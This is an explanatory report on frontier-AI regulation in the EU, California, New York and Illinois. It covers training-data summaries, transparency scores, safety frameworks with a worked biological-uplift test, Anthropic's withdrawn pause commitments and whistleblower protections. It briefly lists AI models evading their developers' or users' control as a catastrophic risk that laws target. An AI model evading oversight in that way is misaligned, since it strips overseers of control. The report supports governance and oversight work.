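Signatories of the Code write their copyright policy in a single document and name the people responsible for it. Their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, must not get around paywalls and must skip sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. They must also obey robots.txt, a file that sets out what crawlers may collect from a website. Signatories take technical measures to stop the model from reproducing protected works, forbid infringing uses in their terms, and give rightsholders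 a contact point for complaints.

These crawling rules apply to crawlers that the developer runs or hires. If a developer downloads a dataset that someone else scraped, copyright law still applies, but the Code does not require the developer to check whether the original crawler obeyed robots.txt. The Code encourages developers to publish a summary of their copyright policy but does not require it, so a rightsholder may have to infer the policy from the training-content summary. A developer can follow every measure in the Code and still infringe copyright, which is for the courts to decide.

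### The same training data, described three times

Suppose the example model's 15 trillion tokens came from public datasets (6 trillion), the developer's own crawler (6 trillion), a licensed news archive (1 trillion) and text generated by an earlier model (2 trillion). The developer might describe these sources as follows.

| Audience | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| AI Office | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens of text. We combined public web datasets, our own crawl, a news archive under a two-year licence, and synthetic text. A classifier trained on reference works kept about one crawled page in five. We used keyword filters and hash-matching to find illegal material. |
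| Companies building on the model | Text from public datasets, web crawling, private third-party datasets and synthetic data. We removed duplicates, advertisements and low-quality pages. |
| The public | More than 10 trillion tokens of text. Public datasets: Common Crawl (snapshots and links listed). Crawler: ExampleBot, January 2023 to March 2026; list of most-scraped domains attached. Commercially licensed text: yes. Synthetic text: generated by our previous model (name and link to its summary). |

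The AI Office gets the most detail about the developer's methods, but only the public entry lists websites. None of the entries includes the number of tokens from each source, because neither the Form nor the public template requires it.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the rules for the public version. A developer must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public training data of its type, such as text or images. For the example model, that threshold is 180 billion tokens, so the developer would not have to name a dataset of 100 billion tokens, many times the size of English Wikipedia. For material it scraped itself, the developer lists the top 10% of domains by volume. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Small websites will rarely appear on these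 lists. The Commission recommends that developers answer questions about unlisted domains but does not require them to.

The developer reports the overall quantity of text by ticking one of three bands, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own template, complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office had adopted the think tank's categories but replaced precise figures with broad ranges. That criticism seems fair for researchers studying how data affects a model, though a newspaper trying to find out whether a developer used its articles would find the list of domains more useful than precise figures.

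### How much developers disclose

The longest-running measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led group of academics began in 2023. They score each company on 100 indicators covering how it built its flagship model, what the model can do and how people use it. Ten companies took part in the first round, and the best scores were between 47 and 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score rose 21 points to 58 in the second round, then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

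The average fell partly because the researchers introduced new indicators and scored some companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, for the first time. The gap between companies is much wider than the change in the average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the latter two shared nothing about their training data or the risks of their models. Large developers such as OpenAI and Google scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

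Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* explains that seven of the thirteen companies in the 2025 round submitted their own reports and the researchers compiled the other six. All the models they scored, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, came out before the EU's duties began in August 2025. The scores therefore show what companies disclosed voluntarily, and serve as a baseline for judging the law. Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's founders, also helped lead the drafting of the Code's Transparency chapter, so it is unsurprising that the Index and the Form cover similar topics.

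Most evidence from after that date comes from the public summaries, and for months there was little of it. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models without a meaningful summary. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched in January for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) and found no summaries from those three companies, or from Anthropic, Meta or xAI. They found four summaries, all from smaller or open developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

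They graded all five documents against 242 criteria, giving full, half or zero marks for each and more weight to the important ones. Each document got one overall grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it). Apertus, a Swiss open model, got an A and an A+, while Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D and an F. In response to a question about whether Microsoft had used public data, the Phi-4 document states that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

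Developers published more summaries as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of these researchers work, had found 39 by 7 August 2026. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 in early December, including new ones from Meta, xAI, Tencent and ByteDance. Some of the increase may come from better searching, but the largest American developers plainly waited until the Commission could fine them, or nearly could. The tracker also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary and lack one, though this count is preliminary because one summary can sometimes cover several versions of a model.

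Blankvoort and colleagues give most large developers a C or C+ for transparency and between a C and a D+ for usefulness. The top grades go to small developers such as the French company Pleias. The grades are not legal verdicts, because the researchers treat the template's optional fields as compulsory to reward developers who go beyond the minimum. Their system also favours developers with little to disclose, such as Bria AI, which trains its image models only on licensed data and scores well.

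### What the summaries leave out

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical of the larger developers' efforts, with grades of C+ and D+. OpenAI published it on time and filled in nearly every field. It names its crawler, GPTBot, and three of its own earlier models that generated synthetic data. But several answers are hard to use:

- Where the template requires a list of domain names, OpenAI gives types of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". A publisher cannot tell from this whether its own site is among them.
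- OpenAI names Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, without giving the snapshots it used. With those, a publisher could look up which of its pages the archive contained.
- Asked whether it has licensing deals with rightsholders, OpenAI ticks neither yes nor no and adds a box marked "Other".
- OpenAI answers "no" to whether it trained the model on users' interactions with it. Under the next question, about its other products, it explains that it may have used conversations from ChatGPT.
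- The crawling period starts in March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, and the summary does not explain who collected the earliest material.
- To exclude pirate sites, OpenAI cites a list from the US Trade Representative. The Code, which it has signed, refers to sites recognised by European courts and authorities.

Other developers have similar gaps. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. Mistral did not name its crawlers, which makes them hard for site owners to block. Google issued one document for a whole family of models, although it had trained them in different ways. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain filters for illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it used them on the model in question. The lab also struggled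 to find the summaries, because several were on legal or help pages far from the rest of the model's documentation.

The missing domain lists are the most serious gap. The template requires them, they are the part most useful to rightsholders, and the AI Office can see that they are missing without inspecting any training data. The vague wording will be harder to correct, because an official would need to know what the developer did before calling its description inadequate.

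### Trade secrets, security and redaction

A competitor that learned exactly how a developer filtered and mixed its data could copy the results of years of expensive experiments. The Commission's template therefore requires less detail where secrecy matters more. For licensed data, a developer only has to confirm that it has licensing deals and give the type of content. It has to name other private datasets only if they are already publicly known, and it never has to publish the exact mix. Anything it gives regulators falls under the Act's confidentiality rules, which require officials to protect trade secrets and store the information securely.

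The case for keeping the domain list secret is weaker. According to the notice, the Commission weighed trade secrets when it chose which details to require, so a developer that withholds the list is substituting its own judgement for the Commission's. Competitors also crawl much of the same web. A site owner can often see a crawler's visits in its server logs but cannot tell from them whether the developer trained on the pages, which a rightsholder would want to know before suing. The AI Accountability Lab noted that no summary mentioned the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. Fear of litigation would explain that omission at least as well as concern about competitors.

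IBM's score of 95 suggests that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which want to know where a model's data came from, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found companies that sell to businesses considerably more open than the rest. Disclosure may hurt a company more if its main product is a consumer chatbot. The high scores of small open developers are weaker evidence that commercial developers can disclose more, since many of these small developers have no secret dataset to protect.

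Security is a better reason to withhold some details. Publishing the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards, or each step of a test on biological weapons, would help attackers. A ranked list of the websites used most in training might also help someone plant misleading text in future training data, although the biggest sites are easy to guess. In most cases the developer can publish what it tested and what it found, and share the dangerous details only with regulators.

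SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A good notice might read: "We removed the names of two reagents from the description of the biology test, because they would help someone repeat the procedure. The scores are complete." A poor one would be: "We removed parts of this section for security and commercial reasons." Readers of the second notice couldn't tell whether the developer had removed an embarrassing result.

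The developer decides what to redact, and nobody has to approve the redactions before publication. The five-year retention rule matters because an official who later obtains the original can compare the two versions. But a developer seldom needs to redact anything, because SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments. The developer can leave an awkward finding out of the summary without marking or justifying the omission.

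## Writing a safety framework and being held to it

A developer's safety framework sets the rules for the risk assessments that it later summarises in its transparency report. The framework lists the severe risks the developer watches for, the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards it will apply and how it will decide whether to go ahead. In the EU, signatories of the Code of Practice promise to adopt a framework for models with systemic risk. California already requires one from large frontier developers, and New York and Illinois will follow.

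### What goes into a framework

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) specifies four risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. To find other risks, signatories must list the large-scale harms their model could cause, drawing on incidents and near misses with similar models, and decide which are systemic risks. They must also write scenarios of how each systemic risk could happen.

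The state laws cover less. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. New York and Illinois use the same definition. It leaves out mass manipulation and any harm that builds up over many small incidents. It also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, so a developer assessing biological risk has to determine what its model provides beyond what a web search would.

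**Capability levels and safeguards.** A framework under the Code divides each risk into tiers, explains where the lines between them fall and outlines the safeguards each tier would require. The developer must also estimate when one of its models will first exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must state its assumptions. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it defines its thresholds and applies safeguards, but doesn't require tiers or a forecast.

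**Acceptable risk.** Signatories must write down their criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, they then use that judgement to decide whether to proceed with developing, releasing or using the model. If the risk is not acceptable, they add safeguards and assess the model again. The state laws require developers to describe how they review their assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, but not to state how much risk they will accept.

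Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of the developer's filters. The state laws therefore require developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff. The Code requires adequate protection until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, since a thief would gain little from it.

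| Element | EU Code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four specified risks, plus others the developer finds | Weapons, autonomous attacks or crimes, and loss of control, above a set scale of harm |
| Capability levels | Tiers, with reasons | Thresholds; tiers optional |
| Safeguards | Outline for each tier | How the developer applies them |
| Acceptable risk | Written criteria, with reasons | How the developer reviews risk before release or extensive internal use |
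| Forecasts | When a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | None |
| Review | At least every 12 months after release, sooner if there are grounds | At least once a year |
| Who can read it | AI Office in full; public may get a summary | Public, with redactions |

The Code also sets deadlines for writing the framework. Signatories must confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Training the example model from the earlier sections took 52 days. If its developer knew on the first day that the run would pass 10^25 FLOP and took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the framework would be due on day 42, before training ended.

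The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation. California's attorney general has no such right under SB 53 and starts from the text on the company's website. New York may go further than California, because the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the new state office consider rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

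### One entry from start to finish

Developers can start from an example framework that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has released into the public domain. METR (2025) based it mainly on the Code. Under the decision rule in an earlier version, which METR wrote from a draft of the Code, the developer compares its measurements with tiers it has already defined, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, weighs how well the safeguards work, and proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable. High-stakes decisions also need independent verification.

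Suppose the company behind the example model had revenue of $2 billion last year and plans a successor that will take 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It has signed the Code and is a large frontier developer under California law. Its framework's entry on biological weapons might work as follows, with invented figures.

The Code requires quick, often automated tests at set trigger points, which a developer can define by time, training computation or user access. This company tests the model's knowledge of virology when training computation reaches 10^25 FLOP and each time it doubles after that (2, 4 and 8 × 10^25). It tests again before anyone outside the company gets access. If the model scores as well as a panel of virologists, the company moves on to a full measurement.

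The company recruits 120 people with undergraduate training in biology and gives them a harmless task that stands in for producing a dangerous virus. All of them may use the web, and half may also use the model with its safeguards switched off. Experts then count how many plans contain no critical error. The framework places a model in the higher tier if the model could raise the success rate by 15 percentage points or more.

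In the web group, 9 of 60 people succeed, or 15%. In the model group, 15 of 60 succeed, or 25%. The measured effect is 10 points, which is below the line. With groups this small, however, the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 60 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 60) ≈ 0.14

Under the framework, the company uses the upper end of the interval, about 24 points, instead of the measured effect as a safety margin. It therefore treats the model as having reached the higher tier.

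For this tier, the framework requires filters that block dangerous biology questions, monitoring of accounts that keep asking them, and extra checks on customers who need the blocked material for legitimate research. It also requires the weights to be protected at the third of five security levels devised by RAND, a research institute. That level is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the most capable state hackers. METR's earlier template used the same level as a minimum.

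**Decision rule.** The company repeats the trial with new participants and the safeguards switched on. It may release the model only if the upper end of the interval is below 15 points and a team of outside testers finds no reliable way around the filters. This time 9 of 60 people succeed in each group, so the measured effect is zero, and the upper end of the interval is about 13 points. The testers find no reliable way around the filters, and the company releases the model. If either condition had failed, the company would have had to improve the safeguards and measure again.

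The entry ends with the name of the executive who signs the decision and a review date 12 months after release. The Code requires an earlier review if, for example, a near miss with this model or a similar one suggests the risk is no longer acceptable.

Most of the numbers in this entry are choices. If the company had set the line at 25 points, the model would have stayed in the lower tier after the first trial, with no need for the extra safeguards. A bigger trial could have had the same effect. With 600 people in each group and the same success rates, the upper end of the interval would have been about 14.5 points, just under the original line. That would be a fair way to reach the lower tier, because a bigger trial reduces the uncertainty. Moving the line after seeing the data would be unfair, but neither the Code nor the state laws set the line.

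### How a company's own text becomes binding

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it prominently, implement it and comply with it. Without a written framework, the state would have nothing to hold the developer to. Publication lets employees, researchers and competitors compare the text with what the company does. Because the developer must also implement and comply with the framework, breaking it violates state law even if nobody has been hurt.

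In the worked entry, the company would break the law if it released the model without the second trial, and the attorney general could seek a civil penalty because the company had not followed its own framework. The company could not defend itself by showing that the model was safer than a competitor's, because the law requires it to follow the framework it wrote. The severity of the violation would still affect the size of the penalty. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that Illinois will also penalise developers for failing to follow their own frameworks. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a researcher who notices a breach can report and publicise it but cannot take the company to court under these laws.

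The developer must also review the framework every year, and if it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The laws set no standard for the justification and nobody has to approve it, so a one-line reference to "the latest science" might be hard to challenge. If a developer raised a threshold in its framework from 15 to 25 points, a useful justification would give the evidence for the new figure and name any existing model that would have crossed the old threshold.

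The wording also seems to allow a developer to change the line, release a model under the new one and explain the change up to 30 days later. In practice, the change would probably become public sooner, because the transparency report, due at release, must cover the steps the developer took to meet its framework.

Under a third duty, no frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to official filings, so it should cover a blog post or an interview. If the company in the example skipped the second trial and announced that it had completed every test its framework required, it would commit one violation by breaking the framework and another by misrepresenting its compliance.

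The ban does not apply to a statement the developer made in good faith if it was reasonable under the circumstances. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exception among the late changes that met opponents' concerns. It protects a company whose careful estimate turns out to be wrong, but an honest belief is not enough if the company had no reasonable basis for it.

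A reader's comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong forum post, objected to the ban itself, arguing that the safest course for a company is to say nothing about catastrophic risk. The worry is reasonable for interviews and voluntary essays, which no law requires. A lawyer who sees a risk of prosecution and no legal benefit in a chief executive's frank remark will advise against it. A developer can't stay silent as easily in the framework and the transparency report, because it has to publish both and can face a penalty for leaving out what the law requires.

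In the EU, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk comes from the AI Act itself, and a signatory's framework is part of its case that it meets that duty. The Commission can therefore object to a framework that is too weak for the risk, even if the developer has followed it perfectly. Under the Code, signatories must also record in each review every time they failed to follow the framework since the last review, and why. If there is a risk of further breaches, they must draw up a plan. Every update to the framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed.

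### The developer sets the bar

According to the Assembly Committee, SB 53 makes developers explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" matters, for example, in outside assessment. California and New York require a framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk, but Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), reads this as a policy that the developer defines for itself, with no obligation to have an audit. A developer that describes a very limited use of outside assessors apparently meets this requirement.

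The duty to comply also gives developers a reason to be vague. The company in the worked entry promised not to release a model whose trial results exceeded a specific number, and anyone with the results can check whether it kept the promise. A competitor might write only that it "considers the results of appropriate evaluations" before release, and it would be almost impossible to prove that it had broken that promise. The developer that makes the most precise promise therefore faces the greatest risk of a penalty.

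New York's wording is slightly more demanding. California and Illinois ask how a developer "approaches" each topic, whereas the New York State Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026) calls for a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" it. The ten topics are nearly identical across the three states. A developer will probably write one framework for all three, so New York's wording could make that framework more detailed, especially if the new state office issues rules on what "in detail" means. Without such rules, a developer could argue that a few paragraphs on each topic are enough.

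The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an outside auditor to report each year on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework requirements, describe material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. An auditor would catch a skipped trial and might well comment on a framework too vague to audit, but the statute does not require an opinion on whether 15 points was the right threshold.

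The EU has the strongest protection against a low bar. The Code's signatories must justify their tiers and acceptance criteria, and keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art". The preamble permits less advanced methods only where those methods can conclusively rule out the risk. But the state of the art depends heavily on what the leading developers do. The AI Office can point to the others if one of them weakens its framework, but if most of them do so within a few months, the standard for judging them falls too.

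There is still a serious case for letting developers write their own rules, because they know their models best and their published frameworks show regulators a range of methods, some of which may later become requirements. This case depends on the frameworks containing something that others can verify. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. Ziosi was also a vice-chair of a working group behind the Code's safety chapter, which has a much longer list of contents for a framework than California's.

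Most changes that weaken a framework from one version to the next occur in a few places. The threshold may move, the safety margin may shrink or disappear, or "will" may become "may". A new clause might let the developer relax a safeguard if a competitor releases a similar model without one. Each of these changes can be a reasonable response to new evidence, and the developer's justification should include that evidence.

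### Anthropic drops its pause commitments

Anthropic's framework was the model for many later ones, and the company supported SB 53. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, it dropped its commitments to pause even if other developers did not.

The change attracted more attention in November. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which a company can meet by either observing or expecting a large enough acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic wrote in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

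Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that its organisers cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. These critics find it damning that Anthropic promised restraint while the danger was distant, withdrew the promise, and then announced that one of the dangers was near.

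The usual defence of such a change is that a pause by one developer achieves little if less careful competitors carry on. The developer that paused would lose its influence over the technology and the means to study the most capable models, which might make the world less safe. Counting expected as well as observed acceleration is also more cautious, because it makes the company act before the evidence is complete. Anthropic has also said it might slow down or hold back, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026).

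The argument about competitors is plausible, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it published its first framework. A commitment to pause is useful mainly when pausing would set the company back, and competition is the reason it would. If competition is also enough to justify withdrawing the commitment, outsiders should have given the commitment less weight from the beginning. The statement that Anthropic may slow down leaves the decision with the company, so neither an employee nor an official could show that continuing had broken a rule.

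SB 53 could not have prevented the change. If the pause commitments were in the framework that Anthropic publishes under the law, Anthropic had to post the new version with a justification within 30 days. If they were in a separate voluntary policy, it had no such duty, because the law requires developers to justify changes only to the statutory framework. A developer can therefore keep its boldest promises in a separate document from its enforceable ones, so readers should check which document a promise is in before relying on it.

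Other published texts are firmer about what a developer should do when its safeguards fall short. The Seoul commitments rule out developing or deploying a model whose risks stay above the thresholds, and METR's earlier template allows development or deployment only when the risk is acceptable. Neither makes an exception for a developer whose competitors are moving faster. However, the Seoul commitments are voluntary, and METR's template binds only companies that adopt it.

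The EU Code binds Anthropic more tightly because the company signed it. Anthropic has promised the Commission that it will decide whether to proceed based on whether the systemic risk is acceptable, and that it will add safeguards and reassess if the risk is unacceptable. This commitment applies whatever Anthropic's own policy now says about pausing. Anthropic writes the acceptance criteria itself but must justify them, and the AI Office can read them in full.

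The ban on misleading statements may be more useful in a case like this than the duty to follow the framework. On 5 November METR, which had seen internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

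To prove that an understatement was a violation, California's attorney general would have to show that the report was materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk or how the company managed it. Anthropic could answer that it had made a reasonable estimate in good faith from the data it had in August. Both sides would need to examine that data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

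## Assigning responsibility and protecting staff who raise concerns

Outsiders who suspect a developer has understated a risk usually can't see the data needed to check, but some of the developer's staff can. The EU Code of Practice therefore requires signatories to decide who manages each systemic risk and who checks that work. Several laws also protect employees who report a danger or a breach.

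### The four roles

Commitment 8 of the Code divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. Risk oversight means supervising the whole process, usually at board level. Risk ownership means managing a risk day to day, including the safeguards and the response to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping the owners assess risks and checking how well they control them. Risk assurance means telling the board whether the whole process is adequate. A signatory must describe who holds each responsibility in its safety framework, which the AI Office can read.

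The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment by considering the ordinary meaning of its words, then the surrounding text and related law, then its purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law. Proportionality keeps demands in line with their aim, so a developer with 40 staff shouldn't need a full audit department. *Effet utile*, or practical effectiveness, favours the reading under which a rule achieves its purpose, so even a small developer could not let the person responsible for the work be the one who checks it.

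The report focuses on the division of roles, which it considers most in need of clarification, and turns its interpretation of the law into a checklist for developers. It also finds that the commitment reflects good practice in other safety-critical industries. The roles resemble the "three lines" model common in banking, in which business units are responsible for the risks they take, a separate risk department monitors those risks, and internal auditors report to the board. This model does not guarantee that risks are controlled, since many banks had risk departments before the 2008 financial crisis, but those departments often lacked the standing to stop profitable business.

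The company from the previous section, which tested whether its model helps people plan how to produce a dangerous virus, might assign the roles as follows.

| Role | Holder | Work on biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Risk committee of the board | Reviews the 15-point line and sees the trial results before release |
| Ownership | Head of research | Answers for the risk, puts the filters in place and signs the release decision |
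| Support and monitoring | Chief risk officer | Runs the trial and tracks how well the safeguards work |
| Assurance | Head of internal audit, with outside help | Checks that the company followed its framework and reports to the risk committee |

A common fault is to make one person responsible both for managing a risk and for assuring the board that it is under control. Suppose the head of research held both roles. The first trial measured an effect of 10 points, but the framework required the company to use the upper end of the range, 24, which would delay the release. The head of research might honestly believe that 10 was the better figure, release the model and tell the board that the process had worked, and the board would hear no other view. An internal auditor could find the mistake just by comparing the decision with the framework.

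A lack of independence is harder to spot when one person does the work and another checks it, but one depends on the other. An auditor is not independent if the head of research sets the audit budget, and neither is a safety team that reviews a trial it designed. A small developer can have a board member or an outside reviewer do the checking.

People who are independent of a project usually know less about it. An auditor may need a virologist's help to judge the trial, and time on the company's chips to repeat a test. The Code requires signatories to give everyone responsible for risk suitable staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power may be the hardest to get when the research team wants the same chips for the next model.

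Reorganisations can also make it unclear who is responsible for what. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD incident-database entry *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The change could have brought safety work closer to the people building the models, or left the monitoring to people who are also responsible for managing the risks. OpenAI has signed the Code, so its framework should show who now holds each responsibility.

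The American state laws are much less specific. They require a developer to describe in its framework the "internal governance practices" that ensure the framework is carried out, but they do not prescribe any roles. A company could probably put one executive in charge of everything and still comply.

### California's two layers of protection

The Code also requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. The signs it lists include staff knowing how to raise concerns and the company not retaliating against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks. Regulators need such workers because if the example company skipped its second trial but announced that it had completed every test, the attorney general would have only the announcement to go on unless someone who should have run the trial reported the omission.

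California protects employees in two layers. The state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a superior. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that SB 53 made this protection more useful by creating new duties that a developer can breach. An employee can now report that the company misled the public about catastrophic risk, failed to report a critical safety incident or did not follow its own framework.

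The second layer, which SB 53 added, covers dangers that may not involve breaking any law. It protects only "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may report the danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The law does not expressly protect going to the press, even if the danger is imminent.

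SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries also applies here, so an employee who foresees 49 deaths apparently has no protection under this layer. The Institute for Law & AI worries that potential whistleblowers will keep quiet because they cannot calculate how many deaths or serious injuries a new and uncertain risk could cause.

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. The board therefore gets information that has not passed through whoever is responsible for the risk.

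If only 20 people may use an anonymous channel and only three of them knew about the skipped trial, the company can easily guess who reported it, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid it from trying to find out. An employee may also hesitate to write to a channel run by the company's lawyers, who owe their duty to the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to have a claim under SB 53 if the company identifies them and retaliates.

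An employee who sues has a considerable advantage. Once the employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can award legal fees. It can also temporarily restrain the company, and in deciding whether to do so it must consider the effect on other employees' willingness to speak. Such a lawsuit is a more serious threat than the official fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

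The attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of covered employees' reports every year from January 2027. Until the first summary appears, there are no official figures on how often staff have used these rights.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act does not appear to add whistleblower rights, so workers rely on the state's general law. That law is broader than California's in two respects. It covers individual contractors, and it protects any worker who reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if only one person might be harmed. Workers usually have to try to notify their employer before going to a public body.

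Illinois follows California more closely. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315 will forbid retaliation against covered employees who report violations of the act or a substantial public safety risk arising from catastrophic AI risk. Large developers will have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell employees about their rights. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a dismissed employee could not sue under it but may have a claim under the state's general whistleblower law.

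The EU's AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish, and can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The tool provides confidentiality, but legal protection against retaliation comes from the EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. Someone who used the tool before then may have had no protection under the directive if their employer found out.

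| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: general law and SB 53 | All employees for breaches; covered employees also for catastrophic dangers | Breaches of law; catastrophic dangers | Government agencies and superiors for breaches; attorney general, federal authorities and certain people in the company for dangers |
| New York: general law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Superiors; public bodies, usually after trying to notify the employer |
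| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Covered employees | Violations of the act; substantial public safety risks from catastrophic AI risk | Includes an anonymous internal channel at large developers |
| EU: directive and AI Office tool | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer, authorities or AI Office; the public in limited cases |

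The directive's protection is the widest of the four and extends to relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. But it operates through the employment laws of EU countries, and most large developers employ their researchers elsewhere. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but the directive probably wouldn't protect the engineer from being dismissed by an American employer for doing so.

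### Did late amendments leave most workers out?

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who was eligible for protection. Two California Legislature analyses partly support this criticism. One lists the "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes to the bill, and the other dates the Assembly's amendments to 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before the governor signed it.

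The effect on workers depends on their jobs and what they find out. Suppose three people at the example company want to report to the attorney general.

| Worker | Protection for reporting that the company skipped a required trial | Protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Biologist on the risk team | Yes | Yes |
| Data-centre engineer on the company's staff | Yes | Uncertain |
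| Contractor who tests the model for dangerous abilities | No | No |

The criticism is right about contractors. Frontier developers often hire them for safety testing, so the exclusion affects people well placed to notice a problem. Some who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they are employees, but few people would want to rely on that before making a report.

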